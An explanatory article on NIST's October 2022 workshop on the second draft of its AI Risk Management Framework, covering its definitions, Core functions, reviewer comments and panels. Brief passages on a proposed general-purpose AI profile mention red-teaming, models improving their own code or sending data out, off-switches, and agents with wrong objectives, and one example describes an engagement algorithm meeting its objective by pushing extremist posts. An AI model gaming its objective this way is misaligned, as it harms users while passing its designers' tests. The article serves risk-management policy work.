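# NIST's Third Workshop on the AI Risk Management Framework, October 2022

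## How the framework reached its second draft

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is voluntary guidance for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US Department of Commerce agency that works on measurement and technical standards, wrote the framework and published version 1.0 on January 26, 2023, after two drafts and three public workshops. The third workshop, held online on October 18–19, 2022, covered the second draft and the Playbook, a companion website of suggested actions that was also still in draft.

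Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The provision, now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, gave NIST's director two years from January 1, 2021 to work with public and private organisations on "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". NIST had to supply standards and practices for building trustworthy systems, assessing them and mitigating their risks. It also had to establish common definitions for properties such as explainability, safety, privacy, robustness, fairness and bias, provide case studies of the framework in use, and align the framework with international standards "as appropriate". It could not require anyone to use a particular technology product. The second draft made substantial progress on definitions, many of which NIST took from international standards, but it had no case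 studies. NIST said those might eventually go into a planned online Resource Center.

Work began on July 29, 2021, when NIST (2021) published a request for information, a public call for written input before any draft existed. NIST later extended the deadline for responses to September 15. It held the first workshop on October 19–21 and counted more than 800 participants on the first day. NIST drew on the responses and the workshop to write its *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021), dated December 13.

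NIST released the first draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) on March 17, 2022, and held the second workshop twelve days later, on March 29–31. The workshop spent two days on the framework as a whole and a third day on harmful bias. NIST took written comments until April 29. Its timeline, *AI RMF Development* (2021), gives the same sequence of drafts and workshops. NIST released the second draft on August 18 and took written comments for six weeks, until September 29. The third workshop began 19 days later.

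### Risk and trustworthiness in the second draft

The second draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, but gives no formula for combining the two. The consequences can be good or bad, an idea NIST adapted from the general risk standard ISO 31000.

NIST's definition covers harm to individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society, the environment and the planet, not just risk to the business. If a bank's loan model refuses creditworthy people, the applicants may lose a great deal while the bank loses very little, and the assessment should include the applicants' loss.

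NIST largely leaves it to the user to decide how much risk is too much. It defines risk tolerance as the readiness of an organisation or stakeholder to bear risk in order to reach its objectives. Law, industry norms and resources all affect this tolerance. However, NIST wrote in the draft that in some of the highest-risk cases, where serious harm is already happening or imminent, or where the risk is catastrophic, development and deployment should stop safely until someone has reduced the risk enough.

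The draft lists several reasons why AI risk can be hard to measure. Laboratory tests may not match what happens in the real world, and early measurements may differ from later ones. A vendor and its customer may use different metrics, and some systems are opaque. NIST also treats AI systems as socio-technical, meaning that their behaviour and risks come from people and institutions as well as from technology. The same model can therefore carry different risks depending on who uses it.

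Seven trustworthiness characteristics, most of them pairs, describe what a good system looks like:

- Valid and reliable: the system is accurate, works without failure under its expected conditions, and keeps its performance when circumstances change (robustness).
- Safe: under defined conditions it does not cause physical or psychological harm, or endanger life, health, property or the environment.
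- Fair, with bias managed: NIST distinguishes systemic bias, which comes from institutions and society; computational bias, which comes from data and algorithms; and human bias, which enters when people interpret what a system produces. Reducing bias does not guarantee fairness, since a system with balanced predictions may still be unusable for people with disabilities.
- Secure and resilient: it keeps out unauthorised users, withstands attacks and unexpected changes, and degrades gracefully when it has to.
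- Transparent and accountable: people can find out about the system, including the fact that they are dealing with one, and there is a responsible party when things go wrong.
- Explainable and interpretable: explainability concerns the mechanism behind an output, interpretability the meaning of that output for the purpose at hand.
- Privacy-enhanced: values such as anonymity, confidentiality and control over personal information guide the design.

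The draft's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI can conflict, and the draft does not rank or weight them. NIST considers a system undesirable if it is accurate but opaque, or secure but unfair. People have to choose the metrics and thresholds for each case. A crosswalk, a table that matches the framework's terms to those of other documents, links these characteristics to the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the European Union's then-proposed AI Act and a US executive order on federal use of AI.

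### The Core and the profiles

The second half of the draft gives practical guidance. Its main part, the Core, lists desired outcomes under four functions. Each function divides into categories, and each category into numbered subcategories such as GOVERN 1.1.

| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Govern | Sets policies, responsibilities and training, and builds a culture of risk management | 6 | 15 |
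| Map | Establishes the context of a system and identifies the risks in that context | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Tests the system, and analyses and tracks the risks | 4 | 18 |
| Manage | Prioritises the risks, responds to them and monitors the results | 4 | 9 |

The Govern function applies throughout the other three, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST expected most users to start with Map once governance was in place, go on to Measure or Manage, and repeat the work as the system and its setting changed. Map should give an organisation enough information to decide whether to build or deploy the system. Users may choose which of the 60 subcategories to use, and NIST said explicitly that the framework is neither a checklist nor a compliance mechanism.

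The draft mentions hiring as a possible application but does not work through an example. Suppose a retailer wants to buy software that ranks job applicants. GOVERN 1.1 concerns legal and regulatory requirements, so the retailer's lawyers identify the discrimination and privacy laws that apply, and the company records how it will comply.

MAP 1.1 covers the system's purpose, setting, users, impacts and underlying assumptions. The retailer records that the software will rank applications for shop-floor jobs, that recruiters will read only the top fifth, and that the vendor trained the model on past hiring decisions. Training on those decisions assumes that they were good. MAP 1.1 ties such assumptions to test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the draft's umbrella term for checking a system, so somebody now has to check whether the past decisions were good.

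Under MEASURE 2.6, the retailer regularly evaluates computational bias and documents the results. Suppose it finds that 24% of the men who apply reach the top fifth, compared with 14% of the women. MANAGE 2.3 then matters because it covers mechanisms for superseding, disengaging or deactivating a system whose outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use. In practice, a named manager needs the authority to switch off the ranking and send every application back to the recruiters.

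The retailer must decide, within the law, whether a ten-point gap is enough to do that. Under MAP 1.5, it determines its own risk tolerance, and NIST supplied no figure. MEASURE 2.6 covers only computational bias, so it would miss human bias, such as recruiters deferring too readily to a candidate's high ranking. The draft addresses that problem in a separate passage on human oversight, where NIST suggests collecting data on how often people overrule a system and why.

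A profile adapts the Core to a particular situation. Use-case profiles apply the functions, categories and subcategories to one application or sector, and NIST's examples are hiring and fair housing. Temporal profiles describe practice at a point in time. A Current Profile records how an organisation manages AI risk now, and a Target Profile describes the outcomes it wants. If a retailer tests for bias only at purchase and wants to test every quarter, comparing the two profiles helps it plan the staff and money needed to close the gap. NIST prescribed no template for either kind and invited outsiders to contribute profiles.

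### What had changed since the first draft

The list of seven characteristics was new. In March, NIST had used a taxonomy with three classes. Accuracy, reliability, robustness and resilience were technical characteristics, which designers control directly and can measure by standard criteria. Explainability, interpretability, privacy, safety and managing bias were socio-technical characteristics, which need substantial human judgement and which nobody could yet measure automatically. Fairness, accountability and transparency were guiding principles. The second draft dropped the three classes, and NIST now said that all the characteristics need human judgement. For example, a computer may be able to calculate an error rate, but deciding what rate is acceptable takes judgement.

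NIST also rewrote the section on who the framework is for. The first draft had four stakeholder groups: AI system stakeholders, operators and evaluators, external stakeholders, and the general public. The second draft replaced these with AI actors, the OECD's term for people and organisations with an active part in an AI system's lifecycle. NIST arranged them around an OECD model with five dimensions (application context, data and input, AI model, task and output, people and planet), which it modified to show testing at every stage. The primary audience works in the first four dimensions, or funds, commissions or governs such work. End users, affected people, advocacy groups and standards bodies fall under "people and planet" and have a consultative role.

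The second draft also changed the definition of AI, which the first had limited to algorithmic processes that learn from data. NIST adapted the new definition from the OECD and an international standard. It describes an AI system as an engineered or machine-based system that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define. It no longer requires learning from data, so a system of hand-written rules could qualify.

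The Core grew from 44 unnumbered subcategories to 60 numbered ones, mostly in Measure, which went from 7 to 18. The first draft had put accuracy, privacy, safety, bias and other characteristics in a single subcategory. The second gave most of them their own subcategories and added one on environmental impact, but transparency and accountability did not get separate subcategories among these evaluations. Third-party software and data, previously a category only under Govern, gained categories under Map and Manage. NIST also wrote the section on profiles, which it had deferred in March, and added an appendix on how AI risks differ from those of ordinary software. One difference it lists is the difficulty of predicting how large pre-trained models will fail.

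It is hard to say which of these changes came from reviewers, because the second draft does not match individual changes to individual comments. NIST wrote that the draft incorporated the feedback it had received, and ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on AI Risk Management Framework Guidance, Announces October Workshop* (2022) likewise credited the second workshop and the comments on the first draft. In UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), five researchers welcomed the end of the three-class split, which they had found confusing. Their approval is only weak evidence of why NIST made the change.

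### The draft Playbook

A subcategory gives only an outcome, such as "Computational bias is evaluated regularly," so a company has to work out who should do the evaluating and how. In the first draft, NIST planned a practice guide as the framework's third part. By August, the guide had become the Playbook, a separate online resource that NIST could update more often than the framework.

For each subcategory it covered, the draft Playbook had an explanation headed "About", a list of suggested actions, a section on transparency and documentation, and references for further reading. GOVERN 1.2, for example, dealt with building trustworthiness into an organisation's policies. According to *NIST AI RMF Playbook Comments* (Kaminski and Haugh, 2022), its "About" text included a warning that without such policies risk management could become subjective across the organisation. One of its suggested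 actions was to outline and document the processes and standards for mapping and measuring risk.

NIST expected people to look things up in the Playbook rather than read it through. NIST's *Playbook FAQ* explains that the material for each category, such as GOVERN-2 or MAP-1, is meant to stand alone, so similar suggestions appear in several places. The suggestions are specific "but not too granular", and users can choose the ones that suit them.

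In August 2022 the Playbook covered only the Govern and Map functions, which have 33 of the 60 subcategories. In FedScoop's *NIST releases expanded artificial intelligence risk management framework draft* (2022), a NIST spokesperson confirmed that work on the other two functions was under way. Reviewers could see how NIST would advise a company to set up its policies and describe its system, but they had no equivalent guidance on testing the system or acting on the results.

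NIST asked how useful the Playbook was as a complement to the framework, how to present the first online version better, and whether organisations could act on its guidance, particularly given their different sizes. It asked for a first round of answers by September 29, the same deadline as for the framework, and invited further comments at the October workshop.

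## What reviewers wanted changed before the workshop

NIST's *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* has 76 entries, a few of them with more than one document. It excludes responses to the March draft, which NIST listed separately in *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework*. Commenters on the second draft included Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Visa, the US Department of Veterans Affairs, the Innocence Project and some private individuals. Their comments were part of the feedback that NIST wanted participants to explore at the October workshop.

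### The seven characteristics

Chris McClean of Avanade, a technology consultancy, wrote in the margins of NIST's draft that "accountable" does not describe an AI system. Only people and organisations can take the blame or pay a penalty when a system fails, so Avanade saw accountability as a condition for trusting a system rather than a characteristic of it. Avanade had a similar objection to "bias is managed", which implies that somebody outside the system manages the bias. McClean also thought "privacy-enhanced" sounded like a marketing slogan.

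Avanade also argued that the list mixes kinds of risk with controls on risk. A system can endanger someone's safety or privacy, so "risk to human safety" and "risk to personal privacy" make sense as categories. Transparency, security and resilience are ways of reducing such risks. If NIST did mean transparency as a category of risk, Avanade wanted it to explain what a transparency risk would be. The confusion could lead a company that used the list as an inventory of risks to count a missing safeguard and the harm it should have prevented as two separate risks.

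NIST's draft partly answers this criticism. NIST called trustworthiness a social concept and tied the characteristics to the behaviour of people and organisations, so the conduct of a system's owner could reasonably count towards it. The passage on accountability is about the responsible party, which is close to Avanade's reading. The mixing of risks and controls is harder to defend. NIST wrote that improving trustworthiness can reduce risk, which makes all seven characteristics sound like controls, but it did not explain how they relate to particular risks.

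Other reviewers were happier with the list but disliked parts of its design. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research group at Georgetown University. CSET's *Comment to NIST on the AI Risk Management Framework* objected to pairs such as "explainable and interpretable" because pairing two terms suggests a special connection or tension between them, and readers may then overlook tensions with the other characteristics. CSET preferred a longer list of single terms. Avanade also wanted to separate transparency from accountability, or else to group transparency with explainability.

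The AI laboratory DeepMind supported the seven characteristics because they were closer to the OECD's approach. But in *DM feedback on the NIST AI RMF second draft*, it complained that the section made trustworthiness look all-or-nothing, when it is a matter of degree and depends on the use. DeepMind had the same concern about "safe", and thought NIST's definition, which rules out harm under defined conditions, ignored trade-offs between risk and benefit. For example, a diagnostic system that misses a few cancers may still be worth using if doctors working alone would miss more.

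DeepMind also asked what NIST meant by "computational bias" in a dataset, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) found the term unclear too. The ACLU (2022) argued that if computational bias includes social discrimination, no purely computational test can evaluate it. It also thought NIST put too much faith in explanations, because the organisation that deploys a system often writes the explanation and can slant it. The ACLU wanted people to be able to correct wrong information, contest a decision and opt out without a penalty.

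The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a community project that catalogues failures of AI systems, thought the sections on security and explainability were too thin. In *AVID Response to the NIST AI RMF*, Butters writes that the group wanted NIST to connect AI more explicitly to traditional security concerns. It also asked for a definition of an AI vulnerability that extends the one used by CVE, the standard public catalogue of software security flaws.

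### Setting a risk tolerance

NIST left each organisation to set its own risk tolerance. It added that a risk management framework might be "not yet readily applicable" where people had not yet worked out how to specify a tolerance. Avanade took this to mean that an organisation without a tolerance might get no benefit from the framework. It wanted simple guidance on choosing a tolerance that the organisation could revise as it gained experience.

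The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association of large technology companies, had been asking throughout the framework's development for criteria to judge how risky a particular use of AI is. ITI wanted the criteria to help companies make that judgement themselves, rather than have NIST label specific uses or whole sectors "high-risk". The criteria would also identify the roles of developers, deployers and users in making the judgement. If NIST could not fit the criteria into the framework, ITI wanted it to start a separate process to develop them.

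NIST did not prescribe a tolerance because the right level varies with the circumstances and changes over time. This is a good argument against giving everyone the same threshold, but a much weaker one against giving them a method, which is what Avanade and ITI had requested.

The ACLU was more concerned with who decides how much risk is acceptable, since a company that profits from a system can easily disagree with the people the system might harm. NIST had given affected communities a "consultative" role, but the ACLU wanted them to be key decision-makers. The ACLU also found it unclear how anyone would decide which risks were "highest" and "lowest", partly because the answer can change. In one study it cited, researchers used harmless-looking details such as age and state of residence to identify people in supposedly anonymous DNA databases. A tool that predicts who will need abortion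 care may pose little risk in one state and a lot in another where abortion is illegal.

ITI asked for a new category under Govern that would let organisations choose which of their AI systems the framework covered, because covering all of them would be burdensome. It pointed out that software analysing weather data does not raise the privacy problems of a hiring system. The ACLU doubted that companies would use such discretion well, and considered it unrealistic to expect a company to give up a profitable tool voluntarily after investing in it.

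The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, wanted penalties. Its *Feedback of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2022) warned that companies could falsely claim to follow the framework and benefit from NIST's reputation without consequence. NIST could hardly grant this request because Congress had ordered a voluntary framework. EPIC also made a related and more realistic request for guidance that regulators could use to design their own enforcement. DeepMind, by contrast, supported voluntary standards. It argued that in many areas the field was too immature for anyone to design good regulation, though voluntary norms could become legal requirements later.

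The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, asked in its *BPC Response to NIST on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk* (2022) for the main text of NIST's draft to include an accountability framework, so that everyone involved in developing a system would know their responsibilities and expect consequences for neglecting them.

Butters reported AVID's view that the draft was in effect written only for corporations with plenty of staff and money. NIST acknowledged that small and medium-sized organisations might face different challenges, but mostly left outside contributors to write guidance for them.

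### Severe risk and when to stop

Several reviewers praised the passage in which NIST wrote that development and deployment should stop in some of the highest-risk cases. EPIC strongly supported it. UC Berkeley's researchers urged NIST to keep it, and showed that the reference to catastrophic risk had a precedent in NIST's work. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework refers users to a security control, which refers them to a risk assessment guide with a rating for a "catastrophic adverse effect" on individuals, organisations or society.

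The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group in San Francisco, wanted NIST to emphasize the passage more and to add procedures under Govern for withdrawing harmful systems. Its example of such a system was predictive policing software built on data from police departments with known unfair practices. It also objected that NIST gave economic risks the same weight as risks to civil and human rights.

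The ACLU objected that NIST made abandoning an AI system sound like an extreme measure, when it is often just sensible. It described a system for detecting fraudulent benefit claims that might cost millions of dollars to build, millions more to audit, and further millions in payments to people wrongly denied benefits. Not using the system could be cheaper, even if the government paid out more in benefits. The ACLU wanted organisations to publish in advance the conditions under which they would abandon a system, and to plan how they would shut it down. It acknowledged that NIST had already included go/no-go decisions and a subcategory on deactivation, but NIST's diagram of the AI lifecycle did not show where an organisation could stop.

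ITI worried that organisations would stop too readily. It asked NIST to state that a risk nobody can measure is not necessarily high, and that missing data does not justify halting all use or development of a technology. Most of the draft's passage is about severe harms that are already happening or imminent, so ITI's request does not directly contradict it. They conflict over catastrophic risks, because a company may have no data on a disaster that has never happened. NIST did not explain in the passage how much evidence would show that a catastrophic risk was present.

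The disagreement was sharper over whether some uses of AI are unacceptable in any setting. EPIC wanted NIST to denounce emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, which it considered "harmful by their very nature". It argued that emotion recognition depends on the false assumption that facial expressions correspond clearly to universal emotions. NIST had written that AI systems are "not inherently bad or risky" and that harm often depends on context. Avanade also questioned that sentence, arguing that a system trained on biased or harmful data could be bad in every context.

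Reviewers also differed over smaller risks. In March, NIST had asked organisations to measure and respond to the risks they had enumerated. In August, it narrowed both MEASURE 1.1 and MANAGE 1.3 to the "most significant" risks. UC Berkeley's researchers wanted both to cover all identified risks. They argued that an organisation could still accept a minor risk, but should do so deliberately instead of ignoring it, and that fixing several minor risks may be cheap. NIST gave no specific reason for the narrower wording, though it argued elsewhere in the draft that trying to eliminate all risk can be counterproductive and that organisations should spend their resources where they matter most. NIST did at least tell organisations in MEASURE 1.1 to document the risks they would not measure, but it included no such safeguard in MANAGE 1.3.

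ITI, a technology industry group, asked NIST to have organisations consider foreseeable unintended uses under the Map function. UC Berkeley researchers similarly wanted organisations to identify "misuse/abuse cases", as well as beneficial uses that the developer had not planned. They thought this was especially important for general-purpose models such as GPT-3, for which a single "intended use" makes little sense. DeepMind again asked NIST to encourage deliberation about complex longer-term risks from advancing AI capabilities.

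### The order of the functions and the problem of measurement

Avanade found it odd that organisations could carry out the functions in any order. It wanted NIST to recommend an order and let organisations adjust it. CSET was pleased with how NIST had clarified the sequence and put Govern before the other functions. The two positions were fairly close. NIST allowed any order once governance was in place, but it also described the order it expected most users to follow, and Avanade was asking it to recommend that order.

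ITI wanted a fifth function, Respond, for incidents such as security breaches, unexpected harm and models whose performance deteriorates. NIST had put incident response under Manage. ITI compared this to merging "Recover" into "Respond" in the Cybersecurity Framework, which keeps the two separate because they involve different people and processes. It feared that without a separate function, companies would underestimate the need to plan for incidents in advance.

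Even with a fixed order, an organisation would still need a way to compare results before it could decide which risks to treat first. Avanade asked how anyone could measure whether a model "is explained" and compare the result with a measurement of safety risk. It also noted that some evaluations would be irrelevant to some systems, since a self-driving lorry probably does not need regular privacy reviews. NIST allowed both qualitative and quantitative methods. Its criteria for setting priorities were impact, likelihood and available resources, which give an organisation a basis for ranking risks but no common scale for comparing results.

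ITI attributed part of the difficulty to a lack of industry consensus on reliable measurement methods, and wanted NIST to acknowledge this. The Bipartisan Policy Center thought that almost everyone would accept goals such as "safe" and "fair", but that it was hard to tell when a system had met them. It proposed adding questions from existing impact assessments, such as the Canadian government's, to the framework itself. It cited a report by Open Loop, a programme that tests policy ideas with companies. The report found that most participating companies looked only at functional risks, such as dataset bias and poor performance, and paid less attention to effects on people's well-being or autonomy. EPIC also wanted more examples in the main text, because companies could rely on examples from NIST in a way that they could not rely on outside contributions.

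Organisations may measure something precisely but still be measuring the wrong thing. DeepMind argued that if nurses use a medical prediction device, the relevant accuracy is that of the device and the nurses' interpretation combined. The ACLU wanted organisations to keep measuring the setting in which a system operates, citing models trained before the COVID-19 pandemic that failed when people's behaviour changed.

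The ACLU also described an algorithm that predicted how much patients would spend on health care, which hospitals used to decide who needed extra care. Black patients had less money and less access to care, so the algorithm predicted lower spending for them than for equally sick white patients, and the hospitals underestimated their needs. Testing how well the algorithm predicted spending could have failed to reveal the problem. The ACLU thought end users and affected communities would be more likely to foresee such misuse, and wanted them to help decide what to measure.

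## The two days of the workshop

NIST (2022) called the October workshop a "capstone" at which AI experts would discuss the feedback so far and next steps. Participants could ask questions about the second draft, comment on the Playbook and talk in an online forum. The Bipartisan Policy Center planned to take part because it still had concerns about the framework.

NIST published an agenda, slides, speakers' biographies and a reading list. Its event page has no recording, transcript or summary, although NIST had posted recordings of the second workshop, as it announced in its *Initial Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022). The public record therefore shows the questions and materials but not the answers. A speaker's job or suggested reading gives some idea of what they knew about but is poor evidence of what they argued.

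Elham Tabassi, who led NIST's work on trustworthy AI, opened the first day with an update. According to the slides, NIST had received 77 sets of comments on the second draft, and 338 over the four rounds since July 2021. In the slides, NIST still listed the draft's four functions, without the fifth that ITI wanted, and repeated that the framework does not prescribe a risk tolerance. NIST had had little time to consider the latest comments, so the slides are weak evidence of which requests it would accept.

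### Other standards and the White House blueprint

The first panel discussed how the framework fits with international standards, industry practice and national strategies. Mark Latonero, a NIST policy adviser, moderated. According to NIST's biographies, Lee Wan Sie worked on Singapore's approach to AI governance and Anneke Olvera worked for Canada's standards council. Nozha Boujemaa, of the IKEA retailer Ingka Group, had led the development of the European Commission expert group's ethics guidelines for AI.

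NIST's (2022) reading list for the panel included ISO 31000, the source of the draft's definition of risk, and a final draft of ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing AI risks. A company that already used ISO 31000 could therefore add AI to its existing process without learning a new vocabulary.

A drawback of the definition borrowed from ISO 31000 was that it counts good outcomes as well as bad ones. In its comments on NIST's draft, Avanade pointed out that most risk management departments do not work this way, and asked for a few paragraphs on why and how they should. MAP 5.1 covers both positive and negative impacts, but MAP 5.3 has organisations assess "benefits versus impacts", so a hospital could easily count faster diagnosis as both a benefit and an impact. The researchers at UC Berkeley noticed that NIST sometimes wrote "impact" when it seemed to mean the risk of an impact.

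Two weeks before the workshop, the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document calling for safe and effective AI systems that mitigate bias and privacy risks. In FedScoop's *AI 'Bill of Rights' must be accompanied by NIST risk management framework*, experts argued that the blueprint needed NIST's work to be effective. Organisations find bias and privacy risks through impact assessments, and NIST had not finished its guidance on those assessments. Several companies often build one system together, so someone also has to decide who does the assessment at each stage.

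The two documents fit together reasonably well, but following the framework would not guarantee the protections in the blueprint. A company could carry out every assessment, set a high risk tolerance and deploy a system that lacks those protections. The White House saw no conflict. At the launch of version 1.0, its science policy chief, Alondra Nelson, said that her office had given NIST "extensive input and insight" and that both documents reflected the administration's approach. FedScoop's *White House science policy chief* also mentions that Republican lawmakers had questioned some definitions in the two documents.

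### Whether profiles would help

NIST called the second panel "Exactly What Is an AI RMF Profile?" The second draft of the framework had no sample profiles, as the law firm Wiley Rein pointed out in *NIST Is Taking Critical Steps Towards an AI Risk Management Framework* (2022). The firm predicted that profiles would probably be the most notable addition to NIST's planned Resource Center.

Avanade doubted that profiles would be much use, because organisations differ greatly in their needs, goals and maturity, even when they do similar work. It thought a few case studies would help. NIST's definition partly supports the objection, because a use-case profile depends on the requirements, risk tolerance and resources of whoever uses it, and an outsider writing a hiring profile does not know these for a particular employer. The objection is weaker against temporal profiles, because an organisation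 can write those for itself.

The best evidence for sector-wide profiles came from cybersecurity. Cherilyn Pascoe, the moderator, ran NIST's Cybersecurity Framework programme, and NIST's slides for the panel cited the Cyber Risk Institute's profile of that framework for the financial sector. Panellist Phillip Collett of American Express sat on the institute's board. Banks could share a profile despite differing in size and maturity, but it is less clear whether employers or landlords could do the same for AI. Another panellist, Snigdha Sharma of the National Fair Housing Alliance, worked in housing, one of the two fields NIST had suggested for a profile.

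Tabassi favoured tailored guidance, saying in Nextgov's *Future NIST AI Guidance Could Take Industry-Specific Approach* (2023) that the trustworthiness characteristics would show up differently in finance, hiring and face recognition, and might have different priorities. She thought groups with expertise in each field should help apply the framework. The Responsible AI Institute likewise expected outside contributors to write most of the profiles.

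### A profile for general-purpose AI

The only suggested reading for the profiles panel was Section 4 of *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022). Anthony Barrett was on the panel, and all four authors had signed UC Berkeley's comments on the framework's second draft. They revised the paper in February 2023, so the current text may differ in detail from what participants read in October.

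Elsewhere in the paper, Barrett and colleagues offered guidance on misuse, catastrophic risk, human rights and reporting that they thought NIST could put straight into version 1.0. Section 4 covers work they expected to take longer. They wanted a profile for "increasingly multi-purpose or general-purpose AI", such as the language models GPT-3 and PaLM and the image generator DALL-E 2. Developers can build many products on one of these models, so a single flaw in it could cause failures in several critical industries at once. A hiring or housing profile would apply only after someone had chosen a use for the model, when its developer would already have made many of the important decisions.

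The profile would apply mainly to the few companies that build such models. A company building a narrow product on top of one would need only parts of it, and a company with a small stand-alone system could ignore it. Barrett and colleagues expected this to keep costs down for most of the industry. They also had a precedent in NIST's ransomware profile under the Cybersecurity Framework, which cuts across sectors.

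They divided the work according to who has the most information and the greatest ability to act. The model's developer would assess risks early in development, prohibit dangerous uses and tell its customers what they need to know. A customer building a medical chatbot would establish the context of that use and ask for any missing information. A customer that substantially extended the model would also have to consider the relevant parts of the profile, because fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) can add capabilities.

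The paper gives sample guidance for each function. Under Map, developers would look for risks after training a model as well as before, because large models can have emergent properties, meaning capabilities or failures that nobody designed and that may be hard to predict. They would list possible misuses and consider asking historians and social scientists how a model might interact with society. They might also estimate possible harm in deaths or lost years of healthy life, to identify scenarios many times worse than others. High-risk factors would include a model's ability to improve its own code or send information out over the web.

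The main suggestion under Measure is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. Developers could also have one model generate tests for another, as DeepMind had done with its language model Gopher. Barrett and colleagues acknowledged that some dangerous capabilities might be difficult or impossible for testers to detect.

Most of the detail is under Manage. Developers would consider releasing models in stages, or giving access through an interface that lets them watch for misuse. They would use trusted training data where possible, limit a model's access to the web, and consider installing an off-switch for the data centre before training begins. They would also set thresholds for unacceptable risk. For instance, a company might decide not to build an agent that could cause physical harm if there was a substantial chance that its objectives were wrong.

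Barrett and colleagues also suggested increasing the computing power used for training by no more than about three times in each step, and testing the model after every step. A developer that wanted to use 27 times as much would need at least three steps (to 3, 9 and then 27 times the original amount), which would give it two chances to find a problem before training the largest model. A threefold increase, or a doubling of the data or the model's size, would call for especially heavy testing.

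This answers Avanade's objection well, at least for the developers of the largest models, who were few and had many of the same problems. But the profile would not settle how much risk is too much. Barrett and colleagues suggested that companies set limits on catastrophic risk, but left them to decide what counts as a "substantial" chance of catastrophe.

### NIST's discussion with industry, and the Playbook

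After the profiles panel, four NIST staff members spent 20 minutes going through the functions. Six members of the NIST team then held an hour-long discussion titled "What We Heard and What We Hope to Hear", according to the agenda (NIST, 2022). Courtney Lang, who led ITI's work on AI policy, moderated. No published source records whether she pressed NIST on ITI's written requests.

The Playbook had no panel of its own, but reviewers had commented on it in writing. UC Berkeley's researchers particularly liked the material on transparency and documentation, and wanted NIST to add links to software tools. They also expected organisations of various sizes to be able to act on the Playbook's advice. They were more optimistic than AVID, the community project that had complained that NIST's draft suited only large corporations. Neither reported a trial with a small company, which would have been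 better evidence.

Participants found the Playbook's format inconvenient because NIST had spread it over many web pages, and they asked for a version downloadable as a single file. They also wanted NIST to give feedback to people who contributed material to the Playbook or the Resource Center, and to let them revise and resubmit it.

Their most substantial request was that the Playbook's guidance on MAP 1.1, the subcategory on a system's purpose and context, have companies ask what harmful behaviour an objective might encourage. For example, a social network might design an algorithm to maximise the time people spend on the site, and the algorithm might do so by showing them extremist posts. The algorithm would be doing what its designers had specified, so a test of whether it met its objective would not reveal the problem.

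### A panel for each function

Reva Schwartz, who led NIST's research on bias in AI, moderated the panel on Map. It covered how to get started with the framework and how to use socio-technical approaches to understand a system's context. The panellists included Stevie Bergman, an ethics researcher at DeepMind, and Harini Suresh of MIT, who studied how choices during a system's development can lead to harm.

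The panel had by far the longest reading list, with about 30 works. One was *Measurement and Fairness*, which concerns the gap between what people want to measure and what they can observe. The health-care algorithm that the ACLU described is an example, because it used spending as a substitute for need. In MAP 2.3, NIST had included "construct validation", which means checking that a measure captures what it is supposed to.

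Several of the listed works were about involving affected people. One was a paper on Suresh's work with activist organisations to design datasets and models. Another was *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, whose title is a useful warning for anyone applying MAP 1.6, the subcategory on regular engagement with stakeholders. A company can consult people regularly and still ignore them, which was one reason the ACLU wanted affected people to take part in decisions.

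The governance panel was about how organisations build a culture of managing AI risk. Kathy Baxter of Salesforce moderated, and the panellists were Rumman Chowdhury of Twitter, Jen Gennai of Google, Sakshi Jain of LinkedIn and David Marcos of Microsoft. All five did this work inside large technology companies, so they were better placed to discuss practice at such companies than at very small ones. NIST had also promised lessons from other fields, and Marcos had some relevant experience from working on privacy and compliance at the National Security Agency.

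Their reading list included Google's process for reviewing projects against its AI principles, and model cards, short documents that describe a model's intended uses and limitations. Companies conduct such reviews and write model cards themselves. Chowdhury was also involved in a new non-profit that ran "bias bounties", competitions in which outsiders look for bias in algorithms.

Jeanna Matthews, a computer scientist at Clarkson University, moderated the panel on measuring risk across the AI lifecycle. The panellists were Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic; David Danks, a philosopher and data scientist at UC San Diego; Ian Eisenberg of Credo AI, who led the development of an open-source assessment tool; and Nazneen Rajani of Hugging Face. The suggested reading included *Reliance on metrics is a fundamental challenge for AI*. Matthews's own list, hosted by Clarkson University,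 included standards for testing ordinary software as well as work on AI ethics.

The timing of tests was already a problem in NIST's draft. Under MEASURE 2.5, an organisation shows that the "deployed product" is safe. UC Berkeley's researchers worried that readers would think they could wait until after deployment to test it, and suggested "the product to be deployed" instead. NIST wrote elsewhere in the draft that organisations should test systems before deployment, so this was probably just careless wording, but it could still mislead someone who looked up only that subcategory.

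The last panel covered practical ways of managing AI risks, and gaps that the framework could fill. Daniel Castro, ITIF's vice president, moderated, according to ITIF's *Building the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2022). Two of the four panellists worked for companies closely involved in employment: Veena Calambur at Workday and Trey Causey at the job site Indeed. Ali Shah of Accenture had worked for the UK's data protection regulator, and Mona Sloane of New York University studied inequality in the design of AI. The reading list included a paper on hiring algorithms and pseudo-science, and a guide to buying AI systems.

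The panels on measuring and managing risk had less material to work from than the other two, because NIST had not yet released the Playbook's guidance for those functions. NIST planned to publish a complete Playbook in January, but Wiley Rein wrote that week that it was still uncertain how NIST would collect feedback on the missing parts.

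## What changed in version 1.0, and what followed

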